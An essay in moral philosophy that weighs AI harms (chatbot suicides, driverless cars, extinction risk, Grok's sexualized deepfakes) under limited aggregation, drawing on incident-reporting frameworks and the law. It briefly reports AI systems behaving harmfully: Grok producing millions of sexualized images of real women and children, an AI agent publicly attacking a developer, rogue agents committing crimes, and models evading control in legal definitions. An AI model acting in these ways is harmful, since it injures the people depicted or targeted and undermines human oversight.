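Vulnerable users may gain more from a chatbot than anyone else. Suppose a chatbot prevents 300 suicides and causes 100 among a million of them. If no one can tell in advance whom it will help, it reduces each person's risk of suicide by 2 in 10,000, and none of them has an ex ante complaint against its release. Ex post, the harms being compared are all deaths, 100 against 300, so under limited aggregation the company may release it.

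But this compares the chatbot only with having no chatbot. If the company could have released a version that prevented the same 300 suicides and caused only ten, each vulnerable user can object to getting the more dangerous one. Pointing to the people the chatbot saved doesn't answer this objection, because the safer version would have saved them too.

People who never use the chatbot may get nothing in return for their risk. If a chatbot helps somebody plan a shooting, as some of the states allege, the people in danger are like those who live under a flight path and never fly. Each may face only a tiny risk, but benefits to others cannot offset it in the way that a user's own benefits can offset that user's risk.

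The argument that users benefit on balance also assumes that they would accept the risk if they understood it. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, for claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. If this is true, even unharmed users have grounds to object. A parent who let a child use ChatGPT because of those claims lost the chance to make an informed decision. Scanlon allows personal reasons of this kind, and their strength doesn't depend on whether the child was harmed.

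### Driverless cars

Driverless cars also kill some people who would otherwise have lived, but they may save many more. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. The company estimates that they had 91 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those cities. The distance is still too short to compare deaths alone, because we would expect only one or two at the average US rate of a little over one road death per 100 million miles.

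Suppose human drivers kill 10,000 people a year in a country of 100 million, and driverless cars would kill 2,000. Of those 2,000 people, 500 would have died with human drivers too, and 1,500 would have lived. Switching would therefore save 9,500 people and kill 1,500 others.

If the benefit is spread evenly, each person's yearly risk of dying on the road falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. No one has an ex ante complaint, because everyone's prospects improve.

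A defender of the ex post view can reach the same answer in two ways. The first is to compare the 1,500 complaints with the 9,500. They are equally strong, so all of them count under limited aggregation, and the larger group wins. The second is to use Steuwer's ranking of people from worst off to best off. Whichever cars we use, the people in the first 2,000 places die, and driverless cars save whoever is in the next 8,000. No place is worse off, so we should switch even under non-aggregation. But this treats one person's death as interchangeable with another's, which a critic who insists on the separateness of persons may not accept.

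The chatbot case is different because without the chatbot, its other users would lose only a little convenience, whereas without driverless cars, other people would die. Endörfer's rule for ambulances allows an activity to cause deaths if it prevents a larger number of comparable harms. The rule therefore permits driverless cars, but it would not permit an unsafe chatbot merely because a billion people find it convenient.

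A driverless car's victim might still object that the car killed them, whereas keeping the car off the road would only have meant failing to save someone else. This objection has some force against a manufacturer, but less against a regulator choosing which cars to allow on the road, because human drivers kill people too.

The ex ante case is weaker if the benefits are uneven. Suppose the cars' sensors often fail to recognize wheelchairs, so the yearly risk to each of 10,000 wheelchair users rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. We would expect about nine more deaths among them and nearly 8,000 fewer in the rest of the population. Each wheelchair user has a complaint of 0.9 against the cars, while everyone else has a complaint of 0.08 against keeping human drivers.

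Under strict non-aggregation, the ex ante view therefore implies keeping the human drivers, even though this leads to thousands of deaths. With a cut-off of 1/20, the smaller complaints count and together easily outweigh the larger ones. On the ex post view, thousands of deaths outweigh nine. We can reach all these results without identifying any individual wheelchair user, because it is enough that each belongs to a group whose members are in more danger than other people.

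As with the chatbot, there may be a better option. If the manufacturer could fix the sensors in a month, wheelchair users could object to a launch before then. But on these figures, about 670 people would die because of a month's delay, and they could object to it just as strongly. A regulator might avoid the conflict by at first allowing the cars only on roads where they are unlikely to meet wheelchair users, such as highways.

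### Present harms and extinction

In public debate, many critics of the focus on extinction say that we should deal first with the harm AI is already doing. Their arguments are usually about probability, evidence and limited attention, though their position can sound like a refusal to let a vast number of possible victims outweigh a few real ones.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say they think extinction by a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely, partly because AI depends on people to run power plants, build chips and lay cables. An AI could do without us only if the economy were fully automated, and people would have a chance to intervene at each major step toward that. They compare the risk to an asteroid strike, which would be terrible but gets little money because it is improbable. Researchers have already documented harms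 from surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions, and governments can pass only a limited number of laws each year.

None of this requires anyone to reject aggregation. A defender of full aggregation would agree that a sufficiently unlikely extinction matters less than a smaller harm that is happening now. Richards and colleagues object to calculations that treat extinction as infinitely bad, because any probability of it above zero then outweighs everything else. But expected harm can be calculated without that assumption, since extinction would kill a finite number of people.

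One way to tell the arguments apart is to keep the probability fixed and change the number of people at risk. If a disaster would kill eight billion people instead of eight hundred, someone who relies on its low probability should become more worried, but someone who compares complaints one at a time should not, because no individual would lose more.

Other critics give similar reasons. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) quote Ryan Calo, who wants to focus on problems such as privacy and bias because they "are actually happening." They also quote Mark Riedl, who points out that research funding and attention are limited. Some critics also distrust the people who warn about extinction. Joanna Bryson, for instance, sees the warnings as an attempt to interfere with regulation.

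Sætra and Danaher reply that organizations routinely manage likely, moderate risks alongside unlikely, catastrophic ones. A chemical company, for example, can clean up its spills while planning for the possible failure of its whole business model. They suggest placing AI risks on a grid by likelihood and impact and responding to each in proportion. They acknowledge that this won't satisfy critics who think the choice of which risks to measure is itself political. It also won't satisfy someone who objects to aggregation, because the grid, like the Delphi scale, combines harms to different people.

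The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is partly about cause and effect. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break it into two steps. First, talk of extinction increases investment and hype, lets technology executives dominate public debate, and turns companies and politicians toward future risks. These effects then draw attention away from present harms.

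Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that such talk caused the rise in investment. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and that faster development then made people more worried about extinction. They add that more investment could also pay for work on present harms. These doubts about the general argument are reasonable, but a regulator with a fixed number of investigators still has to choose which harms they work on.

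The low probability is also open to dispute. The specialists in the Delphi study gave catastrophe much higher odds, though their estimates covered more than extinction and were probably too high. Swoboda and colleagues describe how people could cause extinction by using AI to design new pathogens, which would not require a superintelligence or an automated economy. Richards and colleagues accept that misuse could kill a great many people, so their disagreement with those who warn of extinction is smaller than their title suggests.

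The distinction between present and speculative harms has also become less clear since they wrote in 2023. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states sued in October 2026 over both suicides and "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes.

A critic who refuses to add harms across people still needs a further argument for giving present harms priority. In the chatbot example, if no one can tell who is vulnerable, each user has a one-in-ten-million risk of death. A policy that cut everyone's risk of dying in an extinction by 1 in 100,000 would benefit each user 100 times as much as removing the chatbot risk, so it would come first on the ex ante view. Present victims have the stronger ex ante complaints only if we can identify them in advance, as we can with the users in acute crisis.

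The ex post view better supports the argument. Some chatbot users are almost certain to die, while the extinction policy would probably save no one, so preventing the chatbot deaths takes priority. Under limited aggregation, as in Arthur's case, this holds only if the reduction in extinction risk is small.

Refusing to add up harms across people would also give priority to only some of the harms on the critics' list. It strongly supports the claims of people who may die because of a chatbot or go to prison because of a false facial recognition match. But disinformation, loss of privacy and many effects of bias do only a little harm to most of the people they affect, and the case for treating them as urgent usually depends on how many people there are.

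## Small AI harms spread over millions of people

Calling disinformation or loss of privacy "a small harm to millions" can mean four different things, and objections to aggregation apply to only one of them.

### Four kinds of mass minor harm

On the scale used earlier, a death has a strength of 1,000, a permanent disability 200, a year of lost work 20 and a brief annoyance 0.001. The harms in each of the table's four invented cases add up to 1,000, so under full aggregation each case is as bad as one death.

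| Kind of harm | Example | Total | Strongest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small harms to different people | A million people each get one annoying automated call | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Repeated small harms to one person | 50 people each get 20,000 such calls in a year, about 55 a day | 1,000 | 20 |
| Small contributions to one large harm | A million AI-written applications jam a benefits office, and 50 claimants go a year without income | 1,000 | 20 |
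| An average that hides severe cases | A fitness app costs its million users 0.001 each on average, because its advice permanently disables five of them | 1,000 | 200 |

Critics of aggregation object that no one suffers the total. This is true when a million people get one call each, but someone who gets 20,000 calls suffers all of them. Adding up that person's calls is like adding up the hours one patient spends at the dentist. If anything, simple addition understates the loss, since the last thousand calls are probably harder to bear than the first thousand.

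At the benefits office, each application takes up a little of an official's time, but the claimants can complain of a year without income. Their complaint against any one sender is weak, because that sender's application made almost no difference. They have a much stronger complaint against an agency that could have blocked the flood of applications and did not.

Five of the fitness app's users lose a great deal and the rest lose nothing, so none of them loses the average amount. Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude, which found a severe potential for disempowerment, such as undermining the user's own judgment, in fewer than one in 1,000. Averaged over all the conversations, this would look negligible, but it could still mean more than a thousand serious cases.

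With a cut-off of 1/20, a complaint needs a strength of at least 10 to count against a permanent disability. A complaint about a single call is far too weak, but the strongest complaints in the other three cases all count.

Damage to institutions is harder to classify, because "damage to democracy" can mean serious harm to individuals or only slight harm to each. Gomez and colleagues describe the Pravda network, more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence that feed disinformation into the data used to train AI models. An audit found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's narratives 33 percent of the time. Each false answer does little harm. If together they helped bring about a stolen election or a war, many people would have serious complaints. But if they only left everyone slightly worse informed, the result would be many small losses to different people, which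 critics of aggregation refuse to weigh against a life.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether rules for reporting AI incidents catch harms that build up gradually. They designed a framework for deciding which incidents need an international response, choosing eight criteria from 27 candidates:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Is this type of incident outside the framework's scope, as military uses may be?
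3. Did a model help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights (the numbers that determine how it works) leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate immediately, even if no one has come to harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them as a cluster.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
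6. Does containing the harm require countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a danger elsewhere?

Assessors then escalate the incident, issue an alert or discard it. They escalate severe harms that cross borders and issue only an alert for near misses.

The researchers applied these steps to ten incidents and then varied the details to see what would change the result. They escalated five: a state-sponsored cyberattack, sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm from chatbots, and two Russian disinformation campaigns. An exposed database and an AI agent that publicly attacked a software developer led to alerts. They discarded a military targeting system, OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, and an alleged ricin plot in which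 no one had confirmed that AI played a role.

The fourth criterion decided the deepfake and psychological harm cases. No single image or conversation was severe enough to escalate, but the clusters were. However, the scores are inconsistent. Gomez and colleagues put the deepfakes at level 4 or 5 in aggregate, but they also report that neither cluster got beyond level 3 in any single category of harm. Both reached level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine them. It also has no good description of distress or lost dignity, which were the main harms. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might judge the incidents differently.

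### What the laws count

Gomez and colleagues object that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 assess incidents singly. The criticism is partly right about both laws.

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in "a single incident". The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

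This threshold does not count harms that build up over separate incidents, but other parts of the law have no such threshold. A developer must report a theft of model weights or a loss of control if it causes even one death or bodily injury. Lawmakers narrowed some of these categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

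The $1 billion threshold also adds up small losses to different people, as long as they arise from one incident. If a model acting on its own defrauded 101 million people of $10 each in a single operation, its developer would have to report it. Two hundred separate frauds of $10 million each would not meet the threshold, although the total loss would be about twice as large. A critic of aggregation would object to comparing 101 million losses of $10 with 51 deaths, while a defender of full aggregation would want the separate frauds counted too.

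The EU AI Act treats a single death, or serious harm to one person's health, as a serious incident. But the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would have companies report infringements of fundamental rights only if they interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale", as when a recruitment system excludes applicants because of their gender or ethnicity. That example involves a pattern of decisions, so EU officials would consider more than isolated events. However, they have no explicit rule for grouping separate incidents with a common cause.

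The guidance also covers serious incidents that harm "collective interests" in several countries, such as public health or the functioning of democratic institutions. Companies would have to report these incidents within two days, and deaths within ten. A harm that is still spreading needs a faster response, so the shorter deadline needn't mean that officials consider these incidents worse than a death. The reporting duty applies to high-risk AI systems, and the EU has postponed its framework for those systems to 2027 or 2028, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS.

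The EU's financial rules group incidents explicitly. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers technical failures and cyberattacks at banks and other financial firms. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets its thresholds, most firms must treat recurring incidents as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test for a major incident. To meet that test, they must affect critical services and either involve a malicious intrusion that could lead to data losses or cross at least two other thresholds. These include:

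- more than 100,000 clients affected, or more than 10 percent of those using the service
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- effects in at least two EU countries
- costs and losses to the firm of more than €100,000

The €100,000 threshold covers only the firm's own losses, so adding several incidents together to reach it is like adding up repeated harms to one person. The client threshold does add across people, counting each affected client equally, however slight the effect on them.

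A critic of aggregation can accept this kind of grouping. The Commission's reason is that recurring incidents can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk. If a thousand small faults have the same cause, one repair may prevent them all, and perhaps a worse failure too. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't imply that the thousand small losses outweigh a large one. Besides, the main burden of reporting is paperwork, and few harms are too small to be weighed against that.

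Gomez and colleagues also recommend borrowing from financial regulation for ongoing harms, such as the psychological effects of chatbots. Financial firms monitor fraud losses and raise the alarm when these exceed an agreed tolerance. This seems sensible for small losses, which no one can eliminate. It is less suitable for deaths linked to chatbots, because a victim's complaint is just as strong when the death rate is normal as when it is rising. The proposal also allows fixed thresholds for particular kinds of harm, and the one for deaths could be very low.

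### The Grok deepfakes

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real women and children in photos or put them in sexual poses. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, SpaceDaily reported. That averages about 11,400 an hour, but Gomez and colleagues cite a peak of only 6,700 an hour, so the estimates must have counted different things.

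Gomez and colleagues suggest that each image might score 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, while the millions of images together score 4 or 5. On this scoring, many moderate harms add up to a severe one, but each person in the images already has a serious complaint. In July 2026, the British member of Parliament Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Her objection to sexualized images of herself would be just as strong if Grok had never made one of anyone else.

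In Scanlon's version of contractualism, the insult and the invasion of privacy are grounds for complaint even if the image does no physical or financial harm. Michael McNamara, who helped steer a ban on such tools through the European Parliament, gave a similar reason in the Parliament's press release *AI Act*, describing their purpose as "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people.

The number of images is also a poor guide to how much any one person suffers. If users make a hundred images of the same woman, all of them harm her, and she may also suffer more when a thousand people see an image than when one does. Adding up these harms to her doesn't involve adding across people.

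If Grok refuses such requests, only the users who wanted the images lose anything, and their complaint is weak. Under pairwise comparison, one depicted person is therefore enough to justify the safeguard. The ex ante view also justifies it, even though xAI couldn't know whom users would choose. Suppose the harm has a strength of 20 and each woman with photos online has a one-in-1,000 chance of suffering it. Her complaint then has a strength of 0.02, which is still 20 times that of a complaint about a brief annoyance. The EU's ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026, follows the same reasoning. As AKOS describes it, the ban covers systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, regardless of how many people are affected.

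The number of victims matters again when a regulator must choose between stopping the deepfakes and preventing another serious harm. If each victim's complaint has a strength of 20 and the cut-off is 1/20, 11 victims would outweigh one permanent disability, but no number of them would outweigh a death. Children depicted in deepfakes probably have stronger complaints. Gomez and colleagues recommend adjusting severity scores for how vulnerable the victims are, which fits Voorhoeve's view that a complaint is stronger when the person would be worse off without help.

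Better scores for individual victims would not by themselves have prevented the scandal, because X underestimated how likely the harm was. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service, but none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because X believed its controls were working. Changing how we add up harms would not have corrected that mistake.

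### An index that ranks groups

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes ranking AI harms by how concentrated they are. This might seem to give critics of aggregation what they want, a way to distinguish a severe loss to a few people from a slight loss to many.

They used 816 expert annotations of incidents in a public database, each recording the kind of harm and the group it affected. They then ranked nine groups from least to most severe: artists, subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and the general public. They describe this order as illustrative and let users of the method choose their own.

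The index for a category of harm is the area under a curve that plots the rank of each group against the share of annotations at or below that rank. The area reduces to a simple formula:

index = (average rank − ½) ÷ number of groups

With nine groups, the score runs from 0.06, if every annotation concerns the lowest group, to 0.94, if every annotation concerns the highest. The table gives some of the results and the range of scores each category could get if the groups were ordered differently.

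| Category of harm | Index | Average rank out of 9 | Range under other orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 8.2 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 7.1 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 6.5 | 0.21 to 0.78 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 5.3 | 0.19 to 0.80 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 5.1 | 0.35 to 0.67 |

Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention. Their ranking barely changed when they swapped neighboring groups up to five times, and the top and bottom categories stayed the same even after they removed 80 percent of the annotations. But swapping neighbors is a mild test. Political harms come first largely because the general public is at the top of the list, and a very different order could reduce their score to 0.13.

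The index measures whether harm falls on highly ranked groups, not whether it falls on few people. It would be 0.5 if every annotation in a category concerned workers, who rank fifth of nine groups, and also if the annotations were spread evenly over all nine.

It also doesn't measure how much harm any one person bears. An annotation for a user who died because of a chatbot would have rank 6, while one for a headline that slightly misled the general public would have rank 9. The index doesn't count victims either, since an annotation has the same weight whether the incident harmed one person or a million. It therefore provides neither the total that full aggregation requires nor a measure of the strongest complaint.

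Vei and colleagues note that the method also works with severity ratings for each incident instead of ranks for groups. This would be an improvement, but the index would still be an average, and a few deaths among many trivial incidents could barely change it. A critic of aggregation would need to know the worst loss to any one person and how many others lose nearly as much.

### The case for adding after all

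Even after we separate the four kinds of harm, some losses really are small and fall on different people. Suppose companies replace their telephone staff with AI assistants that waste ten minutes of each customer's time a month. Each customer loses two hours a year, and 100 million customers together lose 200 million hours, as much time as 100,000 people spend working in a year.

A regulator who always dealt with the strongest complaint first might never address a harm that wastes two hours of each person's time, because someone always faces something worse. The loss would continue every year, even though its total may be much larger than that of any harm the regulator prevents. This is the best argument for adding up harms across people, and it doesn't depend on unrealistic numbers. Much of what governments do, from fixing roads to simplifying forms, saves many people a little time or money.

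Defenders of limited aggregation can answer, as Heikkinen did about voting, that small complaints still count when nothing much larger competes with them. If the complaint of losing a 2,000-hour working year has a strength of 20, the complaint of losing two hours has a strength of 0.02. With a cut-off of 1/20, two-hour complaints count against any complaint with a strength of up to 0.4, which is the strength of losing a 40-hour working week. The regulator should therefore fix the assistants even if that means letting four million people each lose a week's work.

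The competing complaints are often even weaker. If better assistants would raise each customer's bills by $5 a year, most customers would gladly pay that to save two hours, so there is no need to add anything up across people. Stopping a fraud that takes two cents from everyone is easier to justify, because the fraudster has no legitimate complaint about losing the money.

Some large totals also consist of repeated harms to the same people. If 50 companies' AI assistants each waste two hours of a customer's time a year, that customer loses 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. A regulator who looks at one company at a time will miss this, and so will one who groups incidents only by root cause, because the assistants may waste time for unrelated reasons. To find these harms, the regulator would have to group incidents by the person they affect.

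The reply is less comforting when the same investigator could either fix the assistants or prevent one person's permanent disability. Under limited aggregation, the investigator should prevent the disability and let 100 million people go on wasting their time. Full aggregation favors fixing the assistants, even if 9,999 people become disabled as a result. The verdict of limited aggregation is easier to accept, since hardly anyone would think it permissible to let a stranger become disabled to save themselves two hours.

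A regulator that reserves some investigators for small harms still faces this conflict, because moving one of them to safety work might prevent a disability. Whether the move is required depends on how we judge risk, as it did with the chatbot safeguard. Suppose the move would prevent one disability on average among 100 million people who each run a separate risk, and no one can tell whose. The investigator should then keep fixing the assistants on the ex ante view, but switch to safety work on the ex post view.

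## Ranking many risks at once and repeating small risks

An investigator choosing between fixing telephone assistants and preventing a disability has two options, but a government listing its AI priorities may have dozens of risks to rank, as the Delphi panel did with its 24. Full aggregation can easily rank a long list because each risk's total depends only on the harm that risk would cause, so adding or removing one risk never changes the order of the others. Under limited aggregation, the order can change because whether a harm counts depends on which other harms it is weighed against.

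### A third risk that reverses the order of two others

Suppose a regulator can stop only one faulty AI system. As before, a death has a strength of 1,000, a permanent disability 200 and a lost year of work 20. The cut-off is 1/20, so lost years of work count against disabilities but not against deaths. The last two columns give each system's score under Voorhoeve's rule.

| System | Harm | Score if only B and C are on the list | Score if A is on it too |
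|---|---|---|---|
| A, a diagnostic system | 1 death | – | 1,000 |
| B, a warehouse robot | 6 disabilities | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| C, a screening program | 100 lost years of work | 2,000 | 0 |

When only B and C are on the list, C ranks first. When A is added, the job applicants' complaints compete with a death and no longer count, so the order becomes B, A, C.

Two agencies with the same values and the same facts could therefore publish opposite rankings. A labor inspectorate with no power over medical devices would rank C above B, while a national regulator responsible for all three systems would rank B above C. If the hospital then replaced the diagnostic system on its own initiative, the national regulator would have to reverse its ranking of B and C.

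Comparing the systems two at a time doesn't produce a ranking either, because the regulator should stop B rather than A, C rather than B, and A rather than C.

A theory about what to do can rank options in a circle without being confused. Tomlin describes a case in which even a utilitarian should accept a circle. Someone must give a prize to one of three candidates. Everyone else would be happiest if Ann won, next happiest with Beth and least happy with Cleo. But Cleo would be so miserable at losing to Ann that, if only those two were in the running, Cleo should get it. So Ann should win against Beth, Beth against Cleo, and Cleo against Ann. This is a good defense of the separate verdicts, but the regulator can't use it to put three risks in order.

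Mann's proposal for choices among more than two options keeps these separate verdicts, because it judges whether complaints are relevant by comparing only two options at a time. Under Voorhoeve's rule, adding A to the list cancels the applicants' complaints altogether. Under Mann's proposal, their lost years are still a reason to stop C rather than B, though not to stop C rather than A.

This seems a more accurate description of what the applicants can object to. But when the reasons form a circle, the regulator needs a way to break it. One simple method, for illustration, is to choose the option whose worst defeat is smallest. A loses to B by 200, B loses to C by 800, and C loses to A by 1,000, so by this method the regulator should stop A. Voorhoeve's rule favors B here. Under both methods, C drops below B once A is on the list, even though B and C have not changed.

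### A fixed line

Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, blame these reversals on measuring complaints against each other. They would use a fixed threshold instead. Complaints above it always count against one another, and complaints below it never count against those above. They suggest setting it where a harm takes away something people need for basic activities such as friendship, learning and play. Death, paralysis and the loss of a finger are above it, while liver spots and hangovers are below.

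A fixed line makes a stable list possible. If a lost year of work is below the line, B comes first and C last, whether or not A is on the list. If it is above the line, the order is C, B, A, the same as under full aggregation. Whether a lost year of work is above the line might depend on whether the applicants could still afford food and a home.

Drawing such a line creates a sharp break. Liao and Lim discuss a one-inch cut just above the line and a 0.9-inch cut just below it. We should then prevent one person's one-inch cut rather than any number of 0.9-inch cuts, and enough one-inch cuts would outweigh a death. They reply that a cut above the line must threaten something important, such as a person's ability to move about, so the two cuts differ in more than length. That may be true of some pairs of injuries, but each harm in Norcross's chain is only slightly less bad than the one before,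 so the reply would have to hold wherever the line is drawn.

The threshold also leaves the harms below it unranked. On the version Liao and Lim prefer, we may prevent these harms but have no duty to, so a regulator may spare five people from liver spots instead of ten. If two wasted hours a year fall below the threshold, a regulator would have no duty to fix the telephone assistants for 100 million customers, even if nothing else needed doing.

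### When one system does several kinds of harm

Most AI risks combine several kinds of harm, which again raises Tomlin's question of whether to measure a complaint against the strongest complaint on the other side or the strongest on either side. Each answer can produce the odd reversals described earlier, and Tomlin argues that each also violates a principle that is hard to give up.

If we compare complaints only with those on the other side, we can treat equally strong complaints differently. In the earlier case, where A kills one person, B disables six and each also makes 11 people lose a year of work, only A's lost years count. The regulator should then stop A even if B makes a billion people lose a year of work.

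If we decide which complaints count by comparing each one with the strongest complaint on either side, equal complaints get equal treatment, but adding a victim to a group can weaken the case for saving it. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew on its way to save 100 people from mild impairments instead of ten from severe ones. If the crew learns that the larger group also includes someone who is dying, the mild impairments no longer count, and the crew has to turn around and save the ten.

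Tomlin also tries rules that combine the two answers. One would count every complaint of a given strength as long as at least one of them passes the test. Suppose A will kill one person and B will cost 52 people a year of work each, so the regulator should stop A. If A will also cost a second person a year of work, that person's complaint passes the test, because the complaints on the other side are no stronger. All the lost years now count. With a death weighted at 1,000 and a lost year at 20, B's total is 1,040 and A's is 1,020. The regulator should now stop B and let the person A will kill die, although the only change is that A harms someone else as well.

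Tomlin fears that no rule can satisfy both principles. Mann replies that the internal logic of limited aggregation is sound and that its principles, once clarified, apply well beyond simple cases. Even so, anyone who defends limited aggregation has to say which of Tomlin's two principles sometimes fails.

### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton argues that every form of limited aggregation also goes wrong when we combine separate choices. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* restates the argument with lost limbs and fingers. The argument works equally well with four AI systems: A will kill one person, B will disable six, C will disable 100, and D will leave 2,000 people out of work for a year.

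| Choice | Harms | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 death, or 6 disabilities | Stop B |
| C or D | 100 disabilities, or 2,000 lost years | Stop D |
| A or D | 1 death, or 2,000 lost years | Stop A |
| C or B | 100 disabilities, or 6 disabilities | Stop C |

Now suppose one company makes A and C, another makes B and D, and the regulator can shut down only one of the companies.

The regulator could shut down the maker of B and D. Some versions of limited aggregation favor this because they first compare A's death with B's six disabilities, which outweigh it, and then compare C's 100 disabilities with D's 2,000 lost years, which outweigh them. But in a choice between A and D alone, the regulator should stop A. The first horn of the dilemma is that adding 100 disabilities to A's side and only six to D's side has somehow made A's side less urgent.

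The second horn of the dilemma is that it could instead shut down the maker of A and C. Together, A and C would then beat B and D, even though A loses to B and C loses to D.

Hart agrees that the first horn would be fatal, but points out that a defender of limited aggregation can avoid it. The second horn is unavoidable because the same four systems can be paired differently. A beats D and C beats B, so shutting down the maker of B and D would also let two losers beat two winners. Since everyone who accepts limited aggregation faces the second horn, they gain nothing by accepting the first as well.

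Hart then argues that the second horn of the dilemma is tolerable. A football team can have the better player in every position and still lose to a team that plays well together. Similarly, complaints affect one another when we combine them, since whether a complaint counts depends on which complaints it competes with.

To explain the verdict about the two companies, Hart proposes pairing each complaint with the opposing complaint closest to it in strength. B's six disabilities cancel six of C's. That leaves one death and 94 disabilities against 2,000 lost years, and nothing remaining on D's side is relevant to the death. The regulator should therefore shut down the maker of A and C. It can tell the six people whom B will disable that it is protecting others from the same harm, which is easier to accept than if it were protecting others from a less serious one.

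Hart treats the two horns differently because, on the first, one side gains far more of the same harm than the other and still becomes less urgent. On the second, neither side gains more in every respect, since one has worse harms and the other has more people. Hart thinks even Steuwer's balancing method faces a version of the first horn.

Horton objects that accepting the second horn makes trivial facts decisive. In his example, one pair of buttons is for stopping either A or B, and another is for stopping either C or D. Someone whose arms are too short to reach both pairs at once makes two choices and stops B and D. Someone with slightly longer arms makes one choice and stops A and C. Hart answers that arm length is irrelevant. If both people can combine the buttons as they like, they each face two independent choices. They face a single choice only if pressing one button disables another,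 so that stopping B means not stopping C.

This reply deals with the buttons, and a regulator that can act only against whole companies does have fewer options. It helps less with ranking risks, because the entries on a list are bundles too. The Delphi panel's 24 categories are one way of dividing up the harm AI might do. Under limited aggregation, merging two categories could change which one ranks first, even if no one's prospects change.

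### Ten billion small risks

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, raises another problem, about choices made one after another. The problem depends on three cases, which Hart (2023) quotes in *Non-Additive Approaches to Aggregation*. In each, a villain makes us choose between two harms. Horton uses numbers in the "zillions", but a billion is large enough.

1. The villain will either give one person a migraine or expose another person to a one-in-a-billion risk of death.
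2. The villain will either give ten billion people a migraine or kill ten people picked at random from another ten billion.
3. The villain pairs each of the first ten billion people with one of the second ten billion. For each pair in turn, he will either give the first person a migraine or give the second a ticket in a lottery. The lottery has ten billion tickets, and he will kill whoever holds one of the ten he draws.

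Most people would choose the tiny risk in the first case and the migraines in the second. Each choice in the third case looks exactly like the choice in the first, so we should choose the tiny risk every time. But then ten people will die to spare ten billion people a migraine, which is the result we rejected in the second case.

Dougherty's argument about the chancy antidote has a similar structure, and Kirkpatrick answered it by pointing out that we may be permitted to do each of several things but not all of them. That answer is less convincing here, because many people would say we are required, not just permitted, to choose the one-in-a-billion risk over the migraine. It would be strange if each step in a series were a duty but the whole series were wrong.

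Hart offers a defender of limited aggregation several possible responses. One is to choose the migraine in the first case. I might run a tiny risk of death to avoid my own migraine, but that doesn't entitle me to impose the same risk on a stranger. Driving to a pharmacy also puts strangers at risk, but Hart replies that everyone accepts such risks as part of living together.

Another response is to distinguish deaths that are very likely from deaths that are certain. Suppose 10,000 people who cannot walk each have an operation that carries a 1 percent risk of death. About 100 will die, yet the surgeons may operate. It would clearly be wrong to hold a lottery instead and take the spinal cords of 100 of the patients so that the others could walk, although each person's risk would be the same. But this may be wrong only because the surgeons would be killing some patients for their organs. Horton's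 villain doesn't use the people he kills to cure anyone's migraine, so the example gives little support to a distinction based on certainty alone.

### Three days, six islands

*Aggregation and Reductio* (Wu, 2021) shows that the problem doesn't depend on risk. Suppose we should save 20 arms rather than one life, and 20 fingers rather than one arm, but one life rather than any number of fingers. Over three days, a rescuer has to choose between saving people on different islands.

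| Day | First island | Second island | Verdict for that day alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms | Save the arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers | Save the fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life | Save the life |
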